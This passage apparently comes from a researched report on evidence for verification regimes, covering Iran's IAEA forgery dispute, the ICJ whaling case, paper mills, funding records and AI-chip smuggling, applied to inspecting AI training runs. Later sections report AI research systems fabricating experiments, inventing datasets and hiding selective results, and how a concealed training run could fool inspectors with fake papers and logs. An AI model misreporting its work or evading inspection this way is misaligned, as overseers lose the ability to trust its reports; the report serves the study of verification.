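Iran mainly argues that the documents against it are forgeries. It says the IAEA took its main claims from Israel, which has attacked Iran, killed its nuclear scientists and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It calls the papers on Varamin "false and fabricated" and doubts that the photographs from Marivan are authentic. It also complains that the IAEA made several accusations for the first time in the report, without showing Iran the supporting documents or discussing them beforehand.

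Iran also argues that the matter is closed. In December 2015 the Board of Governors noted the IAEA's final assessment and ended its consideration of Iran's past work. The IAEA later described two of the four sites as no longer outstanding. Iran says that failing to find sodium sulphate after so many years does not prove that nobody made it. It denies that any photographs show the cameras before the publicity, and says the IAEA should have produced any such photographs. It points out that the IAEA cannot explain some of the enriched particles at Turquzabad either. The IAEA reported no credible sign of a current, structured weapons programme and no diversion of declared material.

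The complaint about procedure is serious. An accused government cannot expose a forgery it has not seen, and Israel had an obvious interest in the outcome. The charge of forgery was not new in 2025, since Iran had made it in 2008 about an earlier set of papers describing weapons studies. Global Issues agreed, arguing that someone had forged them in 2004 around the man it identified as the buyer of the university equipment, whose purchases the IAEA later accepted as innocent. That argument overstates the 2008 finding, since "not inconsistent with" does not mean innocent. But Curveball's invented laboratories had shown that governments could believe false evidence against a country they already distrusted.

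Some of the evidence can be checked without trusting Israel. Inspectors matched photographs of Marivan to the shape of the surrounding mountains, first in commercial satellite images and then at the site. The announcement numbers that contradict the altered company record come from an Iranian government database. These checks make it unlikely that the archive is entirely invented, but they cannot authenticate every page, because a skilled forger could add a false document to a genuine collection. The record of the decision on Gchine comes only from the archive.

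Forged papers would not explain the uranium particles either, so Iran also has to claim sabotage. Some particles from Turquzabad have the same isotopic signature as the uranium metal from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory. A saboteur would have needed some of that material or a very close match. Iran says the IAEA had never told it about this result. The IAEA says it had told Iran, but only recently, and acknowledges that Iran might need more time to reply.

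The 2015 decision is a weaker defence. According to an IAEA statement published by the Financial Tribune, the same assessment found that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. The Board stopped considering the issue without declaring Iran's account true.

There is a further reason to doubt how well Iran's answers were tested. The IAEA reported in 2025 that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential documents. According to Albright and colleagues, these documents included questions inspectors intended to ask. Iran calls the accusation slander. If it is correct, Iran could have prepared some of its records and witnesses in advance.

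On 12 June 2025 the Board adopted a resolution regretting that Iran had not given technically credible explanations for the particles (IAEA, 2025). Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. On 25 June Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the president put it into effect on 2 July. In June 2026 the IAEA was still asking what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium and calling for full inspections to resume, according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026).

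## 2014: the International Court's test for scientific whaling

Japan openly killed hundreds of whales a year in the Antarctic, sold the meat, and said it was doing research. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in The Hague, which settles disputes between countries, and the court had to decide whether the killing was really for research. The dispute between Iran and its accusers was largely about which documents were genuine, but forgery was not the issue in this case.

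The 1946 whaling treaty created the International Whaling Commission, whose members voted in 1982 for a moratorium that set the catch limits for all commercial whaling at zero. But Article VIII of the treaty lets any member government give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers the government "thinks fit". The commission's Scientific Committee reviews and comments on each plan in advance but cannot block it.

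Japan objected to the moratorium, withdrew its objection in 1986, and started research whaling the next season. It gave the permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation set up in 1987 that the government subsidised and supervised. The institute's first Antarctic programme, JARPA, killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. A larger successor, JARPA II, began in November 2005, and Australia sued over it in 2010. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to four that JARPA II was not "for purposes of scientific research" and ordered Japan to revoke its permits.

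### Research, and killing for research

Australia wanted the Court to define scientific research. Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist who testified for Australia, proposed four requirements: achievable aims built around a question or hypothesis, suitable methods (with killing only as a last resort), peer review, and no harm to whale populations. The Court replied that these mostly described one expert's view of good research, which was more than the treaty required, and it offered no definition of its own. It accepted that JARPA II was broadly scientific research because its scientists systematically collected and analysed data on subjects the commission's guidelines recognised.

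Japan could still lose, because the killing also had to be for the purposes of that research. If a whaling company let biologists measure everything it caught, the measurements would be real science, but they would not be the reason for the hunt.

To separate the two, the Court used what can be called a reasonableness test. It asked whether the programme's design and conduct were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". The judges took Japan's aims as given and did not ask whether those aims were important or whether JARPA II was the best way to achieve them. *Whaling in the Antarctic* (International Legal Materials, 2015) misreports this, stating that the Court found the programme "lacked scientific merit". The Court had expressly declined to decide that question.

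Japan first argued that the government issuing a permit was best placed to judge the science, and that the Court could step in only if the decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted that the decision had to be objectively reasonable. The Court agreed that a government may refuse a permit or attach conditions to it. But it held that whether the killing is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception", since otherwise any government could escape the moratorium by describing its hunt as research. The Court therefore expected Japan to explain the basis for its decision, and in practice it counted gaps in the explanation against Japan.

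Australia also quoted statements about Japan's motives, including a Japanese official's 1983 description of the government's goal as "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan said Australia had taken such statements out of context. The Court did not need to settle this, because governments often have several reasons for a policy, and an official who wants to save whaling jobs may still approve a sound study. But those other reasons could not justify killing more whales. The research aims alone had to justify the programme as Japan had designed it and carried it out.

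The Court could therefore rule on the whaling programme's purpose without finding out what anyone had privately intended. The judges looked at seven things: the decision to kill whales at all, the number killed, the method of choosing that number, the match between targets and catches, the time frame, the scientific output, and cooperation with other researchers. Like the "types and quantities" clauses in the weapons treaties, the test depended largely on amounts, and an inspectorate could similarly ask whether the size of a training run fits its declared purpose.

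### Did the whales have to die?

JARPA II's researchers examined whales' internal organs, studied their stomach contents to learn what they had eaten, and estimated their age from the layers in their ear plugs. Both sides agreed that examining a whale's organs requires killing it. Their experts disagreed about how useful the data were, but the Court treated this as a matter of scientific opinion. It found that killing whales was not unreasonable in itself.

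However, Japan had said that it killed no more whales than necessary. It could know that only if it had considered how much its researchers could learn without killing whales, for example by taking small skin samples with darts or tracking whales by satellite. A judge asked Japan what analysis it had done before setting its targets. Japan pointed to two documents. One was a single page from 1997, in which the Scientific Committee summarised its members' opposing views. The other was an unpublished paper on the earlier programme from 2007, two years after JARPA II began.

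Neither recorded the decision at the time it was made. The plan's section on the need for lethal methods was two short paragraphs that mentioned no feasibility study. The Court also noted that it had not heard directly from any of the Japanese scientists who designed JARPA II. They might have described discussions that nobody had written down, although such testimony would have been hard to check.

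### Where the number 850 came from

JARPA's last target had been 400 minke whales a year. For JARPA II, Japan raised this to 850, with both targets plus or minus 10%, and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Japan explained that the new programme was more ambitious. Researchers would monitor the Antarctic ecosystem and build a model of how the three species compete for food, mainly krill.

The judges found that the two research plans had much the same subjects, methods and data. Japan said that the methods were basically the same, and that it had started JARPA II straight away to keep the data continuous. It did not wait for the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA in December 2006. If continuity was the reason, the fleet could have kept to the old maximum of 440 minke whales until the review was finished, but it took 853 in the first season. The Court thought this supported Australia's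 theory that Japan's priority was to keep whaling without a pause.

The judges then examined how the researchers had calculated their targets. To find out whether the share of mature females that are pregnant is falling, for example, researchers choose the smallest yearly change they want to be able to detect, how certain they want to be, and how many years they will allow. A standard formula, which Australia did not dispute, then gives the number of whales they need. The research plan included these figures for minke whales, on the assumption that 90% of mature females were pregnant at the start.

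| Yearly fall to be detected | Whales needed per year, over 6 years | Whales needed per year, over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 2.5% | 210 | 27 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

Doubling the study period cuts the yearly catch to about an eighth. A steady trend produces twice as large a change in twice the time, and detecting a change twice as large takes about a quarter as many whales in total, spread over twice as many years. Accepting a slightly coarser result also reduces the catch. Over six years, researchers would need 348 whales a year to detect a fall of 2%, compared with 663 for a fall of 1.5%.

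The formula can thus justify almost any catch, depending on the inputs chosen. The researchers chose six years for minke whales and recommended a sample of between 663 and 1,617 for this question. They made similar choices for other questions, such as the thickness of the whales' blubber, and the results repeatedly supported a total of about 850. The plan gave little reason for these choices except on one of the six questions, the age at which minke whales become sexually mature. Australia argued that Japan had started with 850 and "retro-fitted" the science.

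Japan's explanations in court did not help its case. It first linked the six-year period to the programme's six-yearly review, then withdrew that explanation and cited the review period for the commission's method of setting catch limits. Lars Walløe, the Norwegian scientist who testified for Japan, thought the minke target was about the right size, but he called the six-year period "arbitrary" and conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained their calculations clearly.

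The Court thought the evidence should allow someone to understand why Japan needed 850 whales when other reasonable-looking choices would have meant killing far fewer, and for most of the calculations the evidence did not. The Court did not say that 850 was wrong, or what number would have been right, and it acknowledged that a badly explained choice may still have a good scientific reason behind it.

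The plans for the other two species, fin and humpback whales, had a more basic problem. The researchers had used a 12-year period for them, so they could hardly review a model of competition between all three species after six years, as they planned to. By their own calculation they needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect the chosen change in the age of maturity, but the target was 50. Walløe described the fin whale proposal as "not very well conceived". Most fin whales lived further north than the research area, and the ships could haul in only the smaller ones, so the sample could not be random. These problems also weakened the case for the larger minke target, which Japan had justified by the need to compare all three species.

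In weapons inspections, a mismatch in scale had usually meant that someone had far too much of something. In the whaling case, the minke target looked too large, and the targets for the other two species were too small. Researchers who really needed all three species would presumably have taken more care with the two they knew least about.

### What the fleet caught

| Species | Yearly target | Whales killed |
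|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in 2005–06, 170 in 2010–11, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after a two-year trial with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after a two-year trial with a target of zero | None |

Japan gave reasons for these shortfalls. It had spared the humpbacks at the request of the commission's chair. A fire had damaged the factory ship, the Nisshin Maru, in 2006–07, and activists from the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society had rammed ships and thrown bottles of acid. The Court accepted that sabotage might have reduced some catches, but minke catches had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described. Australia suggested that the fleet was catching fewer whales because Japanese consumers were buying less whale meat. The Court concluded only that no single reason explained the gap.

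The Court was more interested in how Japan responded to missing its targets than in the shortfall itself. Missing a target is not suspicious in itself, and Australia was glad that the fleet had killed fewer whales. But if the study needed data from 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales, its scientists should have been worried when they got about 450 minke, two or three fin and no humpback whales. They would have had to revise the aims, lengthen the study or find other methods. Japan instead kept the same aims and kept issuing permits with the same targets.

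Japan told the Court that it could still get useful results from smaller catches if it took longer or accepted less accuracy, and that it could study fin and humpback whales without killing them. Both statements may well have been true, but they made it harder to see why Japan had needed 850 minke whales, or why it could not study minke whales without killing them too.

Japan filed its plan with the Scientific Committee in March 2005, and the judges found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met the treaty's requirement to submit the plan for review. Because the plan was on file, the judges could compare what Japan had promised with what it later did, and Japan could not quietly adjust the targets to fit the catches.

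### A long publication list and two papers

JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales by the time of the judgment, and Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from it. Neither was about the programme's stated aims. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, so the papers used data from at most one in every 400 of the minke whales killed.

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2014) cites a much longer list, a document on the institute's website with 100 scientific outputs between 1988 and 2013. But the list covers both JARPA II and JARPA, which had already run for 18 seasons when JARPA II began. It also includes only work based entirely on non-lethal methods, such as photographs and sightings. Such work is good evidence that the institute employed real scientists, but it doesn't explain why they needed to kill whales.

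The Court asked what JARPA II itself had produced. Besides the two papers, Japan listed three presentations at scientific meetings and eight papers submitted to the Scientific Committee. Six of the eight were reports on voyages, one evaluated the programme's trial phase, and one dealt with identifying blue whales from photographs. The institute's 100 outputs show that it was far more productive than the two papers suggest, but only the two-paper figure concerns JARPA II, the programme before the Court.

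The count was only moderate evidence against Japan. Researchers who study long-term trends publish late, and the Court accepted that the main results for minke whales would come after the first six years. But those six years ended in 2011, and most research groups with thousands of samples would have published something from them by 2014.

The last two elements carried less weight. JARPA II had no end date, because Japan said that ecosystem monitoring is continuous. The Court thought that a time frame with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate. It also expected a study of the whole Antarctic ecosystem to involve other research institutions, but Japan's examples of cooperation came from JARPA. However, this kind of isolation could affect an honest programme as much as a dishonest one. Walløe said that foreign scientists might stay away for personal and political reasons, since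 many object to killing whales.

### Paying for research with meat

Selling the meat did not break the treaty. Article VIII requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable and lets their government decide what happens to the proceeds. Japan said that fisheries researchers commonly pay for their work this way. The Court held that meat sales alone do not disqualify a programme, but that a government may not fund the research by killing more whales than the research reasonably needs.

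There was some evidence that money had influenced the design. The 2007 paper favoured lethal methods partly because they could recover the cost of research. Walløe had the impression that "funding considerations" had affected the sample sizes, and saw nothing wrong with that. In October 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for "a stable supply of minke whale meat", which he said people prized for its flavour as sashimi.

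The Court concluded that funding had played a role in the programme's design, but it did not audit the institute or work out how many whales the money accounted for. It used the official's remarks more narrowly, to address Japan's argument that commercial whalers choose valuable species whereas researchers also take less valuable ones. This argument did not help Japan, because almost every whale JARPA II killed was a minke, and the head of the agency had said that minke tasted good.

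The Court also did not declare JARPA II to be commercial whaling. The moratorium covered all whaling except for research and aboriginal subsistence, so once the judges found that the research exemption did not apply, they did not have to identify another purpose. They therefore avoided the problem faced by the visitors to Biopreparat, who had to prove what a programme was really for.

### The dissenting judges

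The four judges who voted against the main finding came from Japan, France, Morocco and Somalia. Owada (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada*, objected to the Court's whole method. According to the summary the International Court of Justice issued with the judgment, he argues that a government deserves a strong presumption of good faith, and that Australia should have had to prove its case with hard evidence. He would have asked only whether respectable scientists, even a minority, supported the programme with coherent reasoning. World Trade Organization judges use this approach to review a country's assessment of a health risk, because they are not qualified to replace it with their own. Owada thought the Court had copied the language of that test and then done the scientific assessment itself.

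Abdulqawi Yusuf found it paradoxical that the Court called JARPA II scientific research and then held that it was not for the purposes of scientific research. He asked what number of whales would have been reasonable. The majority never said, and he doubted that a court could. He thought the ruling amounted to a finding of bad faith that the Court was unwilling to state openly.

Yusuf would have relied on the Scientific Committee. It had been willing to reject bad proposals, recommending against permits for South Korea in 1987 and criticising a Soviet plan in 1990. It made no such recommendation about JARPA II, and in 2012 it recommended using the programme's data, together with JARPA's, in models of the minke population. Yusuf asked why a scientific body would keep reviewing and using the work of a programme that was not for science.

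Ronny Abraham, the French judge, objected that the majority had collected a series of doubts, and that doubts are not enough to show that a programme has a false purpose. He would have ruled against Japan only if its methods had plainly failed to match its aims. Even Xue Hanqin, who voted with the majority, regarded JARPA II as flawed scientific research and would have let Japan correct the flaws at the Scientific Committee's next review.

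An honest programme with poor records could fail the Court's test, because the judges counted missing explanations against Japan without deciding why they were missing. That would be unfair in a criminal trial, but Japan was asking for an exemption from a rule that bound everyone else, and only Japan could know how it had decided how many whales to kill. If the Court had required Australia to prove what Japanese officials were thinking, a government could have protected any programme by keeping no records.

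The Scientific Committee's silence is weaker support than Yusuf suggests. Governments nominate most of its members, and when members disagree, the committee generally does not adopt the majority's view. In 2005, 63 scientists refused to take part in its review of the JARPA II plan because the review of JARPA was not finished, and they separately criticised the plan's aims and methods. The committee's use of the data is more persuasive, but it bears on whether the data were useful, which the Court had not denied, and data can be useful to scientists even if the whales were killed for another reason.

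Yusuf's paradox also disappears if the question is about the number of whales. A study might need 200 whales and take 850. The work on all 850 would be research, but the research would explain only 200 of the deaths. In its 2008 finding on Gchine, the IAEA considered only whether the account it was given was consistent with the evidence. The Court also asked whether Japan's account explained the programme's size.

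### Japan's new programme

Japan accepted the ruling and killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. In November 2014 it proposed a new programme, NEWREP-A, which addressed several of the Court's criticisms. Japan would kill 333 minke whales a year for 12 years, and no fin or humpback whales. This was about 60% below the old target, but only about a quarter below JARPA II's actual average catch.

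A panel of experts reviewed the proposal for the Scientific Committee and reported in April 2015 that Japan had not shown that it needed to kill whales to achieve the programme's aims. The committee was divided. Japan supplied more analysis and then issued the permits, as Article VIII still allowed, and the fleet returned in March 2016 with exactly 333 minke whales. Japan could use the Court's reasoning as a list of what a convincing plan should contain, but the commission had no power to refuse a plan that fell short.

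In October 2015 Japan stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about research on living resources of the sea, or their conservation and use, which also made another lawsuit less likely. No court has ruled on NEWREP-A.

In September 2018 the commission's members rejected, by 41 votes to 27, a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan announced its withdrawal that December and left on 30 June 2019. The next day its whalers began hunting commercially in Japanese waters, and the Antarctic hunt ended, eight years before NEWREP-A was due to finish. By leaving, Japan also gave up the treaty right on which its Antarctic permits depended, so it might have had to stop even if its scientists had wanted to continue. The hunt's early end therefore does not prove that the research had never needed the whales.

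## 2015 to 2026: publications, funding and purchase papers as evidence

The judges in the whaling case could count the papers Japan's programme had produced because Japan listed them, and nobody doubted they were genuine. Analysts looking for a hidden programme have no such list, so they read what a country's scientists publish and try to work out what else those scientists might be doing.

The IAEA routinely uses such documents as evidence. For decades it mainly checked whether a country's nuclear declarations were correct. *Introduction to the JNMM Special Issue* explains that it then decided to judge whether they were complete as well, and that in May 1997 its Board approved a model agreement giving it broader access to information. Inspectors can weigh declared uranium, but they need other sources to learn about an undeclared laboratory. *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear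 Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (2014), an abstract from an IAEA symposium, describes analysts studying papers and patents as part of an effort to detect undeclared work early.

Analysts look first at what the papers are about. Scientists write papers to impress colleagues and win promotion, so they may mention an experiment that their government left out of its declaration. A sudden silence can also be informative, as it was for Flyorov in 1942, but only in a field where honest people would have kept publishing. Under a training moratorium, many honest groups would stop, because officials might hold papers back for review and companies would still have trade secrets to protect. If, to use invented figures, 60% of honest AI groups and 80% of dishonest ones stopped publishing, a group's silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, and would lower the odds of honesty only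 from 9 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

Inspectors can learn more from the names and addresses on a paper than from its text. A researcher may list a university and leave out a military laboratory that also employs him. Analysts can compare the address with those on his earlier papers, look up where his co-authors work, and check which funders he thanks. If most of the engineers behind a hospital's disease model had spent years publishing together on chatbots, an inspector would want to know why they had changed fields. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI, which is few enough to map. But specialists change jobs and often work with one another, so a joint paper is weak evidence that they are also working together in secret. The names may also be false. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026)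 mentions documented cases in which AI-generated articles falsely carried the names of real researchers.

Governments use research records as evidence when they accuse one another. In its annual reports on compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the US State Department has described an attempt by the chemistry department of Iran's Imam Hossein University to buy kilograms of a sedative, supposedly for research. The chemists had studied the drug as an incapacitating agent but had done little veterinary or medical research that would explain the order, and the quantity was too large for the stated use. Laboratories also study such drugs for defensive and medical reasons, so the research record became significant because of the attempted purchase.

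Scher expects this kind of monitoring to work against people who openly break AI research rules, for example by publishing in protest against them. A competent secret project would publish nothing, or only what it wanted analysts to read. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for another IAEA symposium, warns that false information could compromise analysis of open sources, including scientific literature.

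### Papers for sale

Anyone who wants a false publication trail can now buy one. Paper mills mass-produce poor or fabricated research papers and sell them, often one authorship slot at a time, to people who need publications for their careers. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 32,786 articles that experts suspected of coming from paper mills in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*. Such articles were doubling in number every 1.5 years, while all scientific publications were doubling every 15 years. At those rates, the suspected output would grow 16-fold in six years, and the whole literature about 1.3-fold.

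Some of that growth may reflect better detection, because far more people now search for fake papers. Richardson and colleagues accept that fraud on this scale might always have existed unnoticed. They also report that experts generally agree most paper-mill products remain undetected.

Peer review should protect against this, since it adds the judgment of someone outside the author's organisation. To test whether it does, Richardson and colleagues examined PLOS ONE, a large journal that names the editor who handled each article. They looked for editors who had, more often than chance could explain, accepted articles that were later retracted or drew critical comments online, and for authors whose papers went unusually often to those editors. They identified 45 editors, 0.25% of the journal's total, who had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of those it retracted. More than half of the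 45 had also written articles that the journal retracted, and members of one group sent most of their papers to one another.

Networks like this can help an inspectorate, because a mill that sells papers in batches leaves a pattern that no single paper shows. Richardson and colleagues also found 2,213 articles linked by duplicated images. These clustered in the same years and with the same publishers, as they would if someone had produced and placed them together. Duplicated images mean that the studies did not happen as described. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of these articles, so a clean retraction record is poor evidence that an institute's papers are sound.

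The right level of suspicion depends on the field. In the years the researchers studied, journals retracted only about 0.1% of papers on CRISPR gene editing, but at the peak about 4% of papers on cancer and microRNAs, which are short molecules that regulate genes. In July 2026 Lacsina reported in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* that a screening tool had found signs of paper-mill work in a quarter of a million cancer studies. An institute that studies disease mutations would be publishing in a field with many fake papers, and an automated flag on one of its papers would be a reason to examine the paper more closely but would not prove it fake.

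Many papers from paper mills are crude. One organisation that guaranteed publication in certain journals listed 14 of them in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. One journal on its list, which covered HIV care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts. An inspector working with a biologist would quickly spot a paper like that, but she would have more trouble with one written by someone who knew the field.

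### The paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted a paper on how an AI tool had changed research at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that teams using the tool had produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service both referred to the paper, although no journal had published it.

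MIT announced on 16 May 2025 that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) reproduces its letter to arXiv, the website that hosted the paper. MIT wrote that it "has no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and "no confidence in the veracity of the research contained in the paper". It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn because the author had not done so when told to. MIT did not disclose the outcome of its internal review, citing student privacy law and its own policy. In the announcement, it mentioned "misconduct" and noted that the author was no longer at MIT, but it did not say that he had invented the data or explain what was wrong with them.

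Two MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had taken their concerns about the paper to the university, which began its review in early February. Until then, readers had been discussing the results without being able to confirm where the data came from. An inspector should also ask where data came from. If the biomedical institute says its patient data came from three hospitals, she can check that with the hospitals.

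Examining the numbers alone is less reliable. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) explains why, using data that an AI model generates to resemble physical measurements. An enormous number of possible data sets share the same averages and correlations, but only a tiny fraction of them could have come from measuring a system that obeys the laws of physics. Fabricated data can therefore pass every statistical test an inspector chooses, although failing one is still grounds for suspicion.

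### Papers written by AI systems

Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* describes the AI Scientist, a system that takes a general topic, chooses a question, runs experiments on a computer and writes up the results. Jeff Clune, one of its developers, estimated that each paper took 15 hours and cost about $140. A graduate student might need a full semester for a first workshop paper. In 2025 the team sent three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading AI conference, with the organisers' permission, and reviewers accepted one. This was a modest success, since the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and Clune called the papers "okay but not great". But the system used models that are now well out of date.

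At that price, 100 papers would cost $14,000. The chips for a week-long run of 10^22 operations cost about $500,000 in 2025, so an organisation hiding such a run could easily buy a respectable-looking publication list for less than 3% of what it spent on chips.

The AI Scientist ran its experiments, but the AI system in *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) wrote papers about experiments that never took place. Jiang and colleagues gave these papers to three AI reviewers and set the acceptance threshold by running the same reviewers on 200 real conference submissions. The reviewers accepted the fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%, often after raising concerns about their integrity. Direct attempts to detect fabrication were barely more accurate than chance. The experiment had no human reviewers, and its AI reviewers are now old.

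Human experts also miss fabrications, especially when nobody has asked them to look. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 invented citations in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Checking whether a cited work exists takes a minute, but reviewers did not routinely do it.

Newer AI reviewers are good at finding mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from the papers. Litvak did not measure how often the systems flagged sound passages, so a user could not yet tell how much to trust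 a warning. The omissions matter most for an inspectorate, because a paper from a cover programme could be accurate throughout and leave out the second use of the model.

Reviewers are better at spotting flawed research when they can see the logs and code as well as the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two AI systems that carry out research on their own. The systems sometimes made up their own data sets or used only part of the data they had been given, without saying so in the paper. They also favoured experiments that had scored well on the final test, which makes a method look better than it is. Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor to identify the flawed research. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*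 (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites later figures of 53.7% and 81.5% from the same project.

If the auditor errs equally often on sound and flawed research, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.51 / 0.49, or about 1.04, when it has only the paper. With the records, the later figures give 0.815 / 0.185, or about 4.4. If the auditor approves a study, an inspector who started at odds of 9 to 1 that it is sound would reach about 40 to 1 with the records, but would stay near 9 to 1 without them. But these logs were genuine, because the researchers had run the systems themselves. A dishonest laboratory could write false logs, so an inspector would have to compare them with something the laboratory doesn't control, such as the chip rental bills.

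The growing number of papers may also be weakening peer review. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) reports that submissions in early 2026 were up 81% on a year earlier at the smallest journals and 20% at the largest, though it points out that honest growth could produce the same pattern. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* cites a study, reported in *Nature*, which found that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference. In a model by Liu and colleagues, papers that take little effort to write increase reviewers' workload, so more reviewers judge by appearances, which makes it more rewarding to write papers that merely look good. Under the same rules, a field can settle into either careful or superficial review, depending on where it starts. Liu and colleagues used illustrative numbers and do not claim to predict what any real conference will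 do. If they are right, "peer-reviewed" will mean less in some fields than in others, and an inspectorate would need to know which fields those are.

### What funding can show

A funder often knows things about a project that its publications leave out. A grant agreement states who paid and what the institute promised to do with the money. The institute wrote its application to persuade a funder who could refuse, usually before any inspector took an interest. The application probably includes a computing budget. The funder can also identify the experts who reviewed the application. If one of them asked why a model of disease mutations needed so much ordinary text, an inspector could read the institute's reply.

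Many funders can audit what they pay for. Under American federal rules, an agency may examine any records relevant to its grant and interview the recipient's staff about them. Recipients generally have to keep those records for three years after their final financial report. An inspectorate could ask for the results of such an audit, or ask the funder to carry one out. But auditors mostly check whether the institute spent the money on things the grant allowed, so they would approve computer time bought for a disease model regardless of what else the finished weights could do.

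Comparing the grant with the bills can be more useful. Suppose the grant provides $2 million for computing and the chip rental company has charged the institute $7 million. Whoever provided the other $5 million presumably wanted something. It might be a charity that likes the project or a company that wants the model's weights. The gap doesn't show which, but it gives the inspector a specific payment to trace.

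Funding records are weak evidence of a training run's purpose when the money comes from a general budget. A large AI company can pay for a run out of revenue or investors' money without writing an application or promising anyone a particular result. A government laboratory may have one annual budget for hundreds of projects. In both cases the accounts would show that the organisation paid for its own research, but almost nothing about why.

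Funding records can be truthful and still hide the real sponsor behind an intermediary. Biopreparat's institutes could truthfully show money from the Soviet Health Ministry, and a modern sponsor could likewise pay through a foundation or a friendly company. Banks record each transfer, but an inspector would need the cooperation of every bank in the chain, possibly in several countries. Investigators can sometimes trace payments across a border. In an American smuggling case announced in December 2025, prosecutors alleged that a Houston company had received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. But those investigators had the powers of a criminal court, which an inspectorate might lack.

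### False end-use papers for AI chips

The Houston case was about Nvidia chips that companies cannot export from the United States to China without a licence. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, the company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Court documents say they exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million. Prosecutors alleged that shipping papers misdescribed the goods and their recipients. Two other men face related charges and are presumed innocent.

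Exporters rely heavily on end-use statements about who will use the goods and for what. An export case usually depends on where the chips went rather than what anyone trained with them, but an inspectorate would receive the same kind of papers. Suppliers keep these statements on file, but the buyer provides the information, as Iraq did when it bought the fermenter for Al Hakam.

The largest of these cases is still an allegation. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against three men, one of them a co-founder of an American server manufacturer. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and was falsely recorded as their end user, and that many of the servers went to China. They also allege that the defendants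 deceived the manufacturer's own compliance staff and prepared for a government inspection by setting out non-working replicas. If so, the inspectors were checking false paperwork against fake equipment.

Prosecutors had better evidence than the end-use records. The announcement refers to surveillance footage of people preparing the replicas and to messages the defendants sent one another, both made at the time. The case has not gone to trial, so the defence has yet to answer this evidence.

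Suppliers may notice a problem before officials do. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes another case from 2026, in which staff at a chip maker allegedly voiced suspicions about an order for 232 servers worth nearly $62 million. The server company put the order on hold and refunded the buyer's payment. One of the accused later asked the same company for 500 chips for a different customer and provided a certificate naming that customer as the end user.

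Comparing a buyer's stated business with what it bought is sometimes enough to cast doubt on purchase papers. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reports on a Florida case in which the alleged buyer of the chips was a firm called Janford Realtor. Prosecutors say it never did any real estate business, and a real estate firm would have little use for the chips anyway. A biomedical institute is a much more plausible customer for AI chips, so false papers in its name would be harder to spot. These are also only the cases that investigators discovered, so they don't show what share of false end-use papers goes unnoticed.

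### When evidence is cheap to fake

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) models what happens to a test when the people taking it can cheat. It uses the example of car makers who programmed vehicles to emit less during emissions tests than on the road. In the model, an applicant wants approval whether or not he meets a standard. The tester wants to approve only applicants who meet it, and has to announce the rules of the test in advance. The applicant can secretly make his case look better than it is, but doing so places a burden on him that grows with the gap between appearance and truth.

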